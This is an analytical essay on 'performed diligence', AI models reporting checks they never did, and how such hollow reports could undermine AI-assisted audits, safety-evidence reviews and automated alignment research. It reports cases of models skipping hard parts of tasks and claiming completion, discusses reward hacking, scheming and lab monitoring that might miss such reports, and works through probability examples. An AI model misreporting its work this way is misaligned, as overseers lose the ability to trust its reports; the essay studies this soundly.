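# Performed diligence as a threat to AI-assisted oversight and automated safety research

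## What performed diligence is, and what AI models are asked to check

Performed diligence is output from an AI model that shows the signs of careful checking when the model did little or none. This is a problem because people now rely on AI models for a good deal of checking. They ask a model to audit a program, review the evidence that another model is safe, or run experiments in AI alignment (the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), and then act on its report. If the report describes checks that never happened, they have less protection than they think and may have no way of finding out.

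Researchers disagree about how serious performed diligence is. Some think it could defeat the oversight of advanced AI without anyone noticing. Others see it as an ordinary fault of current models that developers will mostly fix, since they have commercial reasons to. A third group expects that well-designed checks can catch it even if training doesn't remove it.

For example, suppose a developer asks an AI model to audit a 40-file program that runs safety tests on new models. A fault in any one of the files could let an unsafe model pass. The model reports that it reviewed all 40 files and found no problems. Its report has a heading for each part of the program, a tick beside each heading and a paragraph on method. But the developer's system automatically logs every command the model issues, and the log shows that the model opened only six of the 40 files.

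That report contains two kinds of statement. "The program has no faults" is a finding about the program, while "I reviewed all 40 files" is a process claim, a statement about what the model did to reach the finding. The finding can be true even if the process claim is false, so a developer who later learns that the program works has learned nothing about whether the audit was worth having. Most of the value of a clean report (one in which the auditor reports no problem) lies in the process claim behind it. If the auditor read only six of the 40 files, "no faults" is evidence about those six, plus whatever they happen to reveal about the rest. A hollow report is one that a model produces by performed diligence.

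A process claim can take subtler forms than a plain first-person sentence. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described some of these in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), which draws mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that Opus 4.5 regularly left large, loosely specified tasks unfinished and then claimed to have finished them. Its output often included a long list of completed items, sometimes with neat checkmarks, and omitted the gaps or played them down. In one case he gave the model a small research project that included reproducing a published paper on the "reversal curse" (language models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A"). The model often skipped substantial parts without saying so. These tended to be the harder parts, where a reader could not easily see whether the work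 was complete.

Greenblatt uses the term apparent-success-seeking for the broader tendency of models to make their output look successful at the expense of other aims. Performed diligence is the narrower case in which the unfinished work is a check. His account is one experienced user's impression, and he acknowledges its limits. He gives models unusually hard tasks and leaves them to run unsupervised for a long time, which probably makes the behaviour more common, and he found Opus 4.6 noticeably better than its predecessor.

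### What falls outside the term

An auditor can do all the work and still be wrong. If the model reads all 40 files but misses a reversed comparison in one, its finding is false even though its process claim is true. This is honest error, and every auditor is prone to it. It is usually described by a catch rate, the probability that an audit finds a fault that is present. A developer can estimate this rate by planting known faults and counting how many the auditor finds, then use it to decide how much to trust a clean report. But the estimate applies only if the auditor did the same work in the real audit as in the trial.

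Performed diligence also differs from inventing facts about the world. If a model cites a court case that does not exist, the reader can search for the case, but a claim about the model's own conduct can be checked only if someone kept a record of that conduct. The distinction is not always clear. A model that writes "all 212 tests passed" without running a test has invented a number, but this counts as performed diligence because the model presents the number as the result of a check.

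Deliberate sabotage differs in its purpose. A saboteur knows of the fault, or wants there to be one, and conceals it to serve some further aim. A model that does this is usually said to be scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Greenblatt does not think the behavior he saw was scheming. He suspects a mixture of motivated reasoning and habits that training rewarded because graders of hard-to-check tasks gave good marks to work that looked complete. When he asked a model directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. This fits his explanation, since a scheming model would have reason to keep claiming that it had. But he also infers from the ready admission that the model may have had the information, at some level, all along.

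A report is hollow when it presents more checking than the model did, whatever the model's motive. A scheming model could file a hollow report as one of its methods, but a model with no hidden objective can file the same report word for word.

### The three delegated jobs

Code auditing is the most familiar checking task. The report typically lists the files or functions the model reviewed, the faults it found with their location and severity, and the tests it ran. An engineer, usually the code's author or the person who approves changes to the shared codebase, reads the report and decides whether to merge, release or rely on the program. In the 40-file case, a fault left after the audit can also distort every later test result, because the developer will use the audited program to judge other models.

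There is steady pressure to give models more of this job. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Anthropic's models wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint on the whole process. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, the computing principle that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the overall speed. A firm in that position can hire more reviewers, accept less review or have models do the reviewing.

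Reviewing safety evidence means reading a developer's case that a model is safe enough to use and judging whether the evidence supports it. The case may be a system card, which reports the developer's tests of a model at release, or a longer risk report. A review restates the developer's argument, assesses each piece of evidence and gives a verdict. The managers who decide on release read the review, and sometimes outsiders such as regulators do too.

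A review that METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, published in May 2026 gives an idea of what checking demands. It covered the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. METR first summarised Anthropic's case, then concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which rested partly on a survey about how staff used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and the framing was flawed. A model could write a fluent summary from the risk report alone, but METR's objections came from examining how Anthropic had built the survey. A hollow review would lack that examination and still look much the same. A log helps less here than it does with the 40 files, because it can show that a model opened the risk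 report but can hardly show that the model weighed the argument.

The remaining job is running alignment experiments. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* says that current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some supervision. Anthropic has also built "alignment auditing" agents, which design evaluations, probe new models for bad behaviour and carry out open-ended investigations, though with many limitations. An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, without a person approving each step. The report on an experiment contains the set-up, the number of runs, any data the agent excluded, the results and an interpretation. A researcher reads it and decides which technique to pursue next, or includes the result in the case for releasing a model.

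Much of what matters in such a report is how the work was done. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that even tasks which look well defined contain many small judgement calls. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the outcome. A sentence like "I read the transcripts and removed the malformed ones" covers dozens of these calls, and a researcher who sees only the finished plot has to take it on trust.

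### Scalable oversight

A competent person with enough time could redo most of the work in the examples above, but that will not always be so. Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever explained the need for it in 2023, when they led an OpenAI team that aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. Transformer quotes them as saying that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". The proposed methods mostly use AI to help the human judge. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides between them. Other methods break a hard judgement into easier parts and give some of those parts to models. The person's verdict then depends partly on whether the models did the work they were given. Bowkis and colleagues apply the term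 to training as well as review, since people who can judge hard work better can also reward the right work when they train the next model.

### The plan to have each model help assess the next

Automated alignment research uses AI agents to do the research meant to make later AI systems safe. In their paper, Bowkis and his co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describe a simple model of how such a programme might run. They based it on several published proposals without copying any one, so it is best read as a sketch of the general idea.

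Developers build a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last: Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on. At any stage, many copies of the current agent, Agent N, work alongside human researchers on how to align its successor, Agent N+1. Their final product is an overall safety assessment, which the paper writes as a conditional probability:

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

The assessment has to show low risk and be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, among many agents that such assessments rated 95% likely not to be scheming, about 95% should in fact not be scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. Before this process can start, people must somehow satisfy themselves that Agent 0 is not scheming. After that, the hope is that each increase in capability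 is small enough for the current agent to do the research needed for the next one.

A footnote in the paper adds that if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, its assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next agent. This condition matters for performed diligence because an agent with no hidden objective could pass the test for scheming and still fail this one by writing hollow reports. Those reports would then be part of the evidence on Agent N+2.

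People's role changes as agents take on more of the research. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents build test environments, monitor other models and try to improve scores on alignment measures, while people choose the targets and assemble the overall assessment. Later, agents also propose new lines of research and new measures, and increasingly assemble the assessments. People then act much like a grant funder, judging results from reports and deciding where money and computing power should go.

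The paper distinguishes three ways the plan could fail. Agents could sabotage the research. The research could fail to find a solution, and everyone would know it. Or the assessment could look compelling but contain serious errors that nobody has detected, so that the developer deploys a misaligned model believing it is safe. The paper sets the first two aside and addresses undetected errors, a wider category than performed diligence because it includes honest mistakes on questions that are hard for anyone to judge. It does, however, list overselling incomplete work among the errors that current models already make.

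### How much work the laboratories already delegate

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with a first set of internal figures. It graded its research and development work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3 a model can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says its model Claude "leads", the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it had reached AL5.

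Anthropic used a Claude-based agent, rather than people, to catalogue the 15,000 tasks behind the index, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. This doesn't show that the 26% is wrong, but anyone who relies on the figure is in roughly the same position as the developer with the 40 files.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public can see only part of this outside review. In the published conclusions, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible. METR attributed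 most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. Staff told METR that the gain came more from AI assisting people than from fully autonomous work. That is consistent with the index, in which most of the work is still below the level at which Claude leads.

OpenAI measures the same thing in agent-workdays. In September it announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June the agents had still been doing less work than the people. By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, as the Russian technology site iXBT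 reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Each of those researchers has reports from at least four agents to read.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 25% on those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. iXBT reports a 29% success rate for building environments to train and evaluate models, which is close to what an alignment experiment requires. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of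 two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents often need close supervision because assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial work to correct. Such mistakes could be honest errors or skipped work, and these success rates do not separate the two.

Figures for safety work alone are scarcer. OpenAI recorded a 77% rise in the human workweeks spent on safety and alignment between January and September, so agents have not replaced people in this field. According to Mint, safety took about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July, but about 12% of the portion that went to AI-driven work. If both percentages use the same definition of safety work, Anthropic's safety research relies on agents more than its other research does.

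Anthropic also described how it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews the record afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 go to a person. Anthropic built these monitors to catch immediate threats and harmful behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. An agent that opens six files and reports on 40 takes no dangerous action at any step, so a monitor of this kind might well let it through.

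## The case that hollow reports would make delegated oversight fail silently

People who see performed diligence as a central danger reason roughly as follows. Training rewards models for making hard-to-check work look complete. A hollow report then leaves its reader far more confident than the evidence warrants, and little that happens afterwards corrects the mistake. This harms safety research more than capabilities research, so oversight methods fail to keep up with the systems they are meant to oversee.

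The two fullest statements of this view are Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* and Bowkis and colleagues' paper on automated alignment research, both from spring 2026. They cover more than performed diligence, and neither main argument depends on the model scheming.

### How training could teach a model to look thorough

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely in future. The grader can be a program, a person or another model. A program can check whether a list is sorted, so a model gains nothing by pretending to have sorted it. But when the task is to audit 40 files thoroughly, the grader may have to judge the audit from little more than the model's report.

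A comment beneath Greenblatt's post explains that training can favour one strategy over another only to the extent that the grader can tell their outputs apart. If the grader gives the same mark to a report based on 40 files and one based on six, training doesn't favour the full audit, and the partial one takes less work. Over many such tasks, the model learns to produce the appearance of thoroughness that both reports share.

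Greenblatt thinks poor grading of hard-to-check work is the main cause of the behaviour he saw. He guesses that models skip work because training rewarded them for leaving out the parts where they might fail visibly and for keeping quiet about it. Training may also have rewarded finishing early, for instance by penalizing long outputs or by counting a run as a failure if it exceeded the amount of text the model could handle. An auditor with these habits would read the easy files, avoid the difficult ones and still report on the whole program.

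He infers this from how models behave in use, and he isn't sure to what extent better grading would fix the problem, since some training tasks may be structured in a way that rewards appearances. He says character training and inoculation prompting have both fallen short as remedies. Character training tries to give a model a particular personality, including honesty. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, hoping it won't learn to cheat in general.

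Greater capability may not help either, because the mechanism depends on what the grader can see. A stronger model does better work, but it is also better at making poor work look good. Greenblatt's impression is that appearance has been improving faster than substance wherever checking is hard. He extrapolates to a future he calls "Slopolis", where even highly capable AIs produce sloppy but good-looking work in fields where results are hard to check or experts can't settle their disagreements. The AIs themselves may not know that the work is poor.

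Slopolis is one of Greenblatt's several caricatures of the future. In "Hackistan", models cheat flagrantly, and people often find out afterwards but can't eliminate the cheating. In "Schemeria", the models are schemers and people have evidence of it, while in "Lurkville" they are schemers who haven't been caught. "Easyland" is the fortunate case. At the beginning of 2025, Greenblatt thought the future might resemble Hackistan. By April 2026, he thought Slopolis was more likely around the time AI research becomes fully automated, though he expects reality to be a mix.

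John Wentworth made an earlier version of the argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), under the heading "Slop, not Scheming". He was criticizing research on preventing models from doing harm even when they try to, which he thought addressed a small part of the risk. In his scenario, a laboratory asks its first really useful AI how to align a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability. The answer looks fine at first glance. Nobody can test it without building a superintelligence, so the laboratory builds one, and the answer turns out to be wrong.

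One of Wentworth's variants comes close to performed diligence. The researchers sensibly ask the AI to attack its own proposal, or to prove that it will work. They get persuasive arguments with fatal gaps, because an argument that sounds good to a particular group of researchers is much easier to find than a solution. Greenblatt describes his concern as similar to Wentworth's, but he is more hopeful that some people inside AI companies would notice the problem and could do something about it.

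### What a clean report is worth

Some simple probability shows how much the reader of a hollow report loses. The numbers here are illustrative. Take the 40-file program again, and let p be the probability, before any audit, that it contains a fault. Let c be the auditor's catch rate, and assume that the auditor never reports a fault that isn't there. A clean report can then come about in two ways. Either the program has a fault and the auditor missed it, which has probability p(1 − c), or the program has no fault, which has probability 1 − p. The chance of a fault given a clean report is the first of these divided by their sum:

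P(fault | clean report) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10% and an auditor who reads everything catches 90% of faults. The numerator is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the denominator is 0.01 + 0.9 = 0.91, and the result is about 1.1%. The audit has cut the risk to about a ninth of its earlier level, which may well be enough for the developer to go ahead.

Suppose the auditor read only six of the 40 files. If the fault is equally likely to be in any file, the auditor had a 15% chance of opening the faulty one, so the catch rate is 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135. The same formula then puts the remaining risk at 8.8%, only slightly below the 10% before the audit. But the developer still believes the risk is 1.1%, because the report says the auditor read all 40 files.

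A cautious developer might ask for three audits. If all three are clean and the developer believes they were thorough and independent, it will calculate the chance that all three missed a fault as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, and its estimate of the risk will fall to about 0.01%. The actual risk is 6.7% if each auditor picked its six files at random, independently of the others, and 8.6% if all three opened the same six.

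| Audits, all with clean reports | Risk the developer believes | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| One, all 40 files read | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| One, six files read | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Three, each reading its own random six | 0.01% | 6.7% |
| Three, all reading the same six | 0.01% | 8.6% |

More audits of this kind make the developer's mistake worse. After one hollow report, the developer underestimates the risk by a factor of eight. After three, the developer underestimates it by a factor of about 600 if the auditors chose their files independently, and nearly 800 if they chose the same ones. It would take 16 independent six-file audits to achieve what the developer thinks one audit achieved, and no number of audits would be enough if every auditor skipped the same 34 files.

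Two of the simplifications overstate how well the audits work. Copies of one model probably tend to miss the same faults even when they read everything, so three thorough audits would leave the risk above 0.01%. Greenblatt found that models skip the harder parts of a task. If faults are also concentrated in the harder files, an auditor that read six easy files would catch fewer than 13.5% of the faults.

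### Why nobody finds out

An engineer can check a reported fault by looking at the line in question, but a clean report gives no specific line to check. A model could write "I reviewed all 40 files and found no problems" whether it opened all 40 or only six, and an engineer who reads only the report can't tell which happened.

Faults in ordinary software tend to show up in use. The program crashes, a customer complains, and somebody asks how the audit missed the fault. But the program in this example tests whether new models are safe. When it fails, an unsafe model passes, and at the time that result looks the same as a safe model passing. The developer learns of the fault only if the model later does something bad enough to notice.

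Charlie Griffin, who works with Bowkis's team at the UK AI Security Institute, generalises this point in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). He argues that there is often a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. For example, giving a new drug to a patient is very informative but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is harmless but may not show what it does in a person.

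People who train AI to be economically productive can move along this scale gradually, having a model trade with imaginary money, then trade with real money, then run a company to maximise its value. They learn more and risk more at each step, and Griffin thinks an irresponsible company would learn something useful even from the last. For the alignment of a superintelligence, the direct experiment would be to deploy a misaligned one and observe the catastrophe. A safe substitute is to ask human evaluators whether the research looks good, but a hollow report passes that test because it is made to look good.

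Bowkis and colleagues compare this with the history of science, which is full of bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, without supporting evidence, according to the paper. They abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics still progressed, because researchers built on one another's hypotheses, found that some of them failed, and revised them. This process works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, the authors argue, it may not work at all, because one overly optimistic assessment could put a misaligned AI into use before anybody finds the error. They conclude that agents have to get the difficult judgements right the first time.

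Hollow reports can also weaken later work. Greenblatt notes that an AI taking over a project often accepts misleading write-ups left by earlier AIs. A false claim about how the work was done then becomes a premise of the next report, and someone who reads only that report may never see where the claim came from.

### From single reports to an overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues write mainly about larger judgements than a code audit. They borrow Jan Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, and fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could say precisely how. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement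 is systematically flawed.

An overall safety assessment depends on at least two difficult judgments. Researchers can't measure directly whether an advanced AI is aligned, so they use proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or readings of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how well a good score predicts what the AI would do with real power, and somebody has to combine many such results into one probability. If developers train agents on human verdicts about these questions, the agents learn the flaws in the verdicts, and their errors will tend to be ones that human reviewers also miss.

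People make such errors too. The paper gives five reasons why those of AI agents would be harder to spot:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice, so those that remain are concentrated where people don't look.
- **Alien mistakes.** Agents may go wrong in ways that no person would. The paper's example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so tips off the model under test.
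- **More correlated research.** Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to share their errors as well.
- **Research volume.** Agents produce much more work than people, so an assessment may draw on a body of evidence whose connections nobody can trace. Reviewers may also hurry.
- **Arguments people can't evaluate.** A method for aligning a superintelligence may depend on concepts that humans are unable to follow.

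Optimisation pressure is the factor most directly relevant to performed diligence, since it is Greenblatt's account of training applied to research. Volume also matters, because a reviewer with 50 reports to read has little time to ask whether the work described in any of them was done. Alien mistakes and incomprehensible arguments would trouble a reviewer even if the agent had done every check it claimed, so making process claims honest would not remove them.

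The paper adds that errors will spread further once agents design their own measures of alignment, because a flaw in a measure affects every later study that uses it. If the agent that introduced the measure claimed to have validated it but hadn't, all those studies would depend on one hollow report.

#### Ten papers with one assumption

Shared errors can make an assessment badly wrong even when every piece of research in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that the current agent has written ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If the ten are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But suppose they all assume that the persona selection model, a recent theory of why AI assistants behave in human-like ways, correctly describes the agent. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers is undermined at once.

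The paper gives no numbers for this, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new agent is scheming, and that each paper is certain to report a good result if the agent isn't scheming and has a 50% chance of doing so if it is. Ten good results from independent papers lower the probability of scheming to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory shared by all ten papers is false, in which case they would all report good results even if the agent is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher, and further papers built on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

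This is the same problem as the three auditors who all skipped the same 34 files, except that the shared gap is an assumption instead of unread files. Both gaps can also occur together. If every copy of an agent has learned to skip the same tedious validation step, ten papers will share an unreported weakness.

Some of these links are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others are not, and the paper points out that they can change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training (gradient hacking), every earlier result that assumed this was impossible would fail at once. A developer might ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most. That would leave less evidence to combine, but the developer would have to trust the agent's selection, which is also hard to check.

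### Why safety research might suffer more than capabilities research

Greenblatt argues that hollow work will slow safety research more than capabilities research. If it slowed both equally, it would be a nuisance and might even provide extra time. He judges, without having measured it, that overselling currently does only modestly more damage to safety work than to capabilities work. He expects the gap to grow because companies will first fix the kinds of overselling that cost them money, which are mostly the easier ones to notice.

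Greenblatt described capabilities research in *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A company can give a model a small, self-contained research task, such as training a small language model to a fixed level of performance in less time. The result is a number, which leaves little room for bluffing. Researchers can also see when they are halfway there, and separate improvements usually add up. Patel objected that larger ideas take much longer to validate, such as scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's performance to its size and training data. Greenblatt replied that machine learning has few such deep ideas compared with mathematics, and that progress mostly comes from good intuition about the details of experiments.

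Safety research has some tasks like this, but fewer, and no comparable number measures its final result. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues more broadly that capabilities work is eventually tested against something objective, such as revenue, while alignment work is judged only by humans, whose judgement may be faulty. The commenter adds that a company can recover from a failed capabilities project and try again, and thinks capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

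Greenblatt thinks the benefit to safety work depends on how companies make their models reliable enough for capabilities research. Safety work would gain little if they collected better training data for capabilities tasks that are fairly easy to verify, or steered the research towards simple metrics. Developing oversight methods for questions on which people largely agree would help with parts of safety work. Finding general techniques that make good habits carry over from easy tasks to hard ones would, he thinks, mostly or fully solve the problem, provided the models weren't scheming.

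A second problem is that if a model does poor safety research for its level of ability, people need a more capable model to get the same amount of useful work, and more capable models are more dangerous if misaligned. Greenblatt also expects that people will eventually have to hand almost all safety research over to AIs, perhaps in a great hurry. Managing that handover well from one generation of AIs to the next is open-ended and conceptually difficult, with results that are hard to check, and he finds current models weakest at this kind of work.

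A comment in the forum discussion *Anti slop interventions* (2025) raises an objection to Wentworth's version of this argument. If the AI's ideas about safety sound good but don't work, why would its ideas for improving itself be any better? By this reasoning, an AI that produces only slop should never become a superintelligence.

Griffin's point about feedback largely answers this. Developers can discard a bad idea for improving a model when an experiment shows that it doesn't work, but a bad safety idea may never get such a test. Slop still slows capabilities research, because sorting good ideas from bad takes computing power and researchers' time, so the argument depends only on the difference between its effects on the two fields. Progress in the two fields has no common unit, so Griffin says what matters is whether people solve alignment for a given level of capability before AI reaches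 that level.

### How well the argument holds up

#### Whether feedback is really missing

Carlsmith is more optimistic than the commenter on his essay. He argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that much alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He concedes that empirical research is harder to judge than a task with a single score, and that conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it, is harder still. But he expects automated empirical work to help greatly with automating the rest.

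Waiting may also help. A commenter on Greenblatt's post distinguishes work that is hard to check from work that is hard to check now. Nobody can tell today whether a strategy memo is right, but in six months its predictions will have come true or not, and a developer could train on the results. The commenter doubts that this would work for the hardest cases. Two years may not be enough to show whether a programme of alignment research was any good.

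One reply to Griffin is that AI progress, though rapid, has so far been continuous, with smaller gaps between successive models. If that lasts, a mistaken assessment of one model might show up as minor misbehaviour in its successor, in time to correct the mistake. But Greenblatt suggests in the interview with Patel that once AIs match the best human researchers in the field, they might make four or five years of progress in one year. Even if no single step were large, people would have much less time to learn from each one.

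For performed diligence, I think the premise about missing feedback is weaker than it looks. A developer can read the log, repeat an audit or plant a fault without putting anything dangerous into use, whereas nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence is aligned by releasing it. So a false report about simple process steps goes unnoticed only if nobody checks. The premise still applies to claims such as "I considered whether these results would generalise", which no log can confirm or refute, and an overall safety assessment depends heavily on such claims.

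#### Whether people are a better baseline

The paper suggests that AI research could contain more errors that reviewers miss than human research does. It supports this with arguments about how agents are trained and used, but doesn't report an experiment in which reviewers look for errors in both kinds of work.

The history of science shows that the human standard isn't very high. Whole fields have believed things that were false, and human researchers share methods, teachers and fashions much as agents share training data. In another reply to Griffin, a commenter points out that people also find it hard to do alignment research without a measurable goal. A commenter on Greenblatt's post observes that wishful thinking and hidden mistakes are common in any large organisation, where looking competent helps people get hired and promoted. This commenter thinks the fault may be easier to fix in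 AIs, because changing a model takes fewer resources than reforming an organisation.

In one respect, hollow reports seem worse from AI than from human auditors, because models are copied. A human auditor who signs off files he never opened risks his job, and his conduct is little evidence of how his colleagues work. If a model has learned the habit, every copy of it probably has the habit too, so a developer who orders three audits from that model probably gets the same fault in all three. Unlike with people, though, a developer who tests one copy carefully learns something about all of them.

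#### Whether the framing is too technical

One forum commenter thinks the paper defines the problem too narrowly. As the commenter reads it, the paper treats safety research as an engineering loop in which agents work through a set of evaluations, and the hard part is doing each one properly and adding up the results. The commenter says some of the worst failures happen because everybody in the loop has accepted the wrong question.

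One example is the pricing of complex credit products before 2008. Analysts did the mathematics competently, but they estimated correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Another is aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked as specified. Human-factors researchers from outside engineering had to explain how pilots lost track of what the automation was doing.

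The paper allows for something like this. The theory that the ten papers share is a mistaken frame, and a footnote lists steering a body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise. But the objection goes further, because a better method of combining evidence won't reveal a question that nobody asked. Honest process claims are limited too, since an agent could read all 40 files, report truthfully on every one, and still leave the developer at risk because the program tests for the wrong thing.

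#### Whether readers would be fooled for long

The arithmetic above assumes that the developer takes each report at face value. Another forum commenter thinks people will instead know that much AI research is slop, without knowing which parts, and will give all of it less weight. Oversight would then become less productive, but people wouldn't be badly misled. Greenblatt's view is fairly similar. He thinks Slopolis would be reasonably possible to notice at the time, although he also thinks AI companies are biased against noticing it.

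To apply such a discount to the same illustrative numbers, suppose the developer knows that half of all audits cover only six files but can't tell which half. The average catch rate is then about 52%, and the developer estimates a 5.1% chance of a fault after a clean report, which is correct on average. The developer has lost much of the benefit of auditing but knows this, and can wait or check the program some other way.

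This works only if the developer knows roughly what share of the reports is hollow, which can't be learned from the reports themselves. A developer who guesses 5% when the truth is 50% would put the risk at about 1.5% and be off by a factor of more than three. To estimate the share correctly, somebody has to compare a sample of reports with what the agents did.

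## The case that this is an ordinary fault that training will mostly correct

People who take the milder view mostly accept Greenblatt's description of how models behave. They think models picked up some bad habits from imperfect grading, that these habits annoy paying customers, and that developers can see them well enough to train them away.

An employee of an AI company, whom another commenter calls Sam, gives the fullest statement of this view in a long reply to Greenblatt's post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He praised the post warmly and said he was probably one of the people Greenblatt was arguing against, since he sometimes calls current AIs "pretty aligned".

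### The worse faults that have not appeared

Sam starts from what people used to fear. A few years ago it seemed plausible to him that AIs as capable as today's would do some of the following, and he thinks they do none of them:

- game their training, by modelling the training process and doing whatever earns a high reward, even in unfamiliar environments
- pursue harmful goals, such as gaining power, persistently and in many contexts
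- scheme to subvert their training, audits and other oversight
- take strategic steps to cover up their mistakes, and deny them when asked
- try to influence the world beyond the task, for instance by steering money to causes they like

He does see models following rules of thumb that work well where success is easy to verify. On other tasks they try only superficially and misreport how much they got done. He attributes this to learned heuristics rather than strategy, and thinks this makes it easier to detect and measure. A model that habitually ends every audit with a row of ticks will probably do so in a test too, whereas a scheming model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. Sam thinks the main harm is that models are less useful than they could be on certain tasks.

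He also complains that people count each new problem, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), as bad news about alignment but don't count the absence of a feared problem as good news. He guesses that he would once have given about a 15% chance that an AI able to do roughly all of a company's coding would coherently game its training, and he now says about 5%.

The UK AI Security Institute has since tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a research agent and found no spontaneous attempts to compromise safety research. This supports Sam's view on scheming, but it is little evidence about performed diligence, which requires no intent to compromise anything.

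Greenblatt agreed with much of the reply. He accepted that current models don't pursue harmful goals, scheme or meddle outside their tasks. He was less sure about how they behave in training, where he thinks some OpenAI models have reasoned fairly hard about the grader and how to score well with it.

He also thinks the good news is smaller than Sam suggests, because he never expected much scheming this early. As best he can reconstruct, in mid-2024 he would have put the chance of scheming at about 2% for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026. He therefore learns little when such a model doesn't scheme.

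He had also expected companies not to release models that obviously cheat, because he thought the cheating would be easy to train away. Companies released such models anyway, and this bears more directly on the milder view. Either the training was harder than he thought or the companies didn't try hard enough, and neither explanation is encouraging for a view that relies on developers to fix ordinary faults.

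Greenblatt now thinks that training produces more predictable results than he expected. People at AI companies tell him that everyday misbehaviour usually has an obvious cause. If so, a developer can often trace a bad habit to the tasks that rewarded it and change them. Overall, he thinks misalignment is technically easier to reduce at a given level of capability than he used to, but that companies will do a worse job of reducing it.

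### What Sam concedes

Sam first wrote that he hadn't underrated the importance of the behaviour. He later struck that out and said he probably had underrated it before reading an early draft of the post. Greenblatt's examples also persuaded him that the behaviour is more common than he had believed, at least when models work alone on very hard tasks and people rely on them to criticise their own output.

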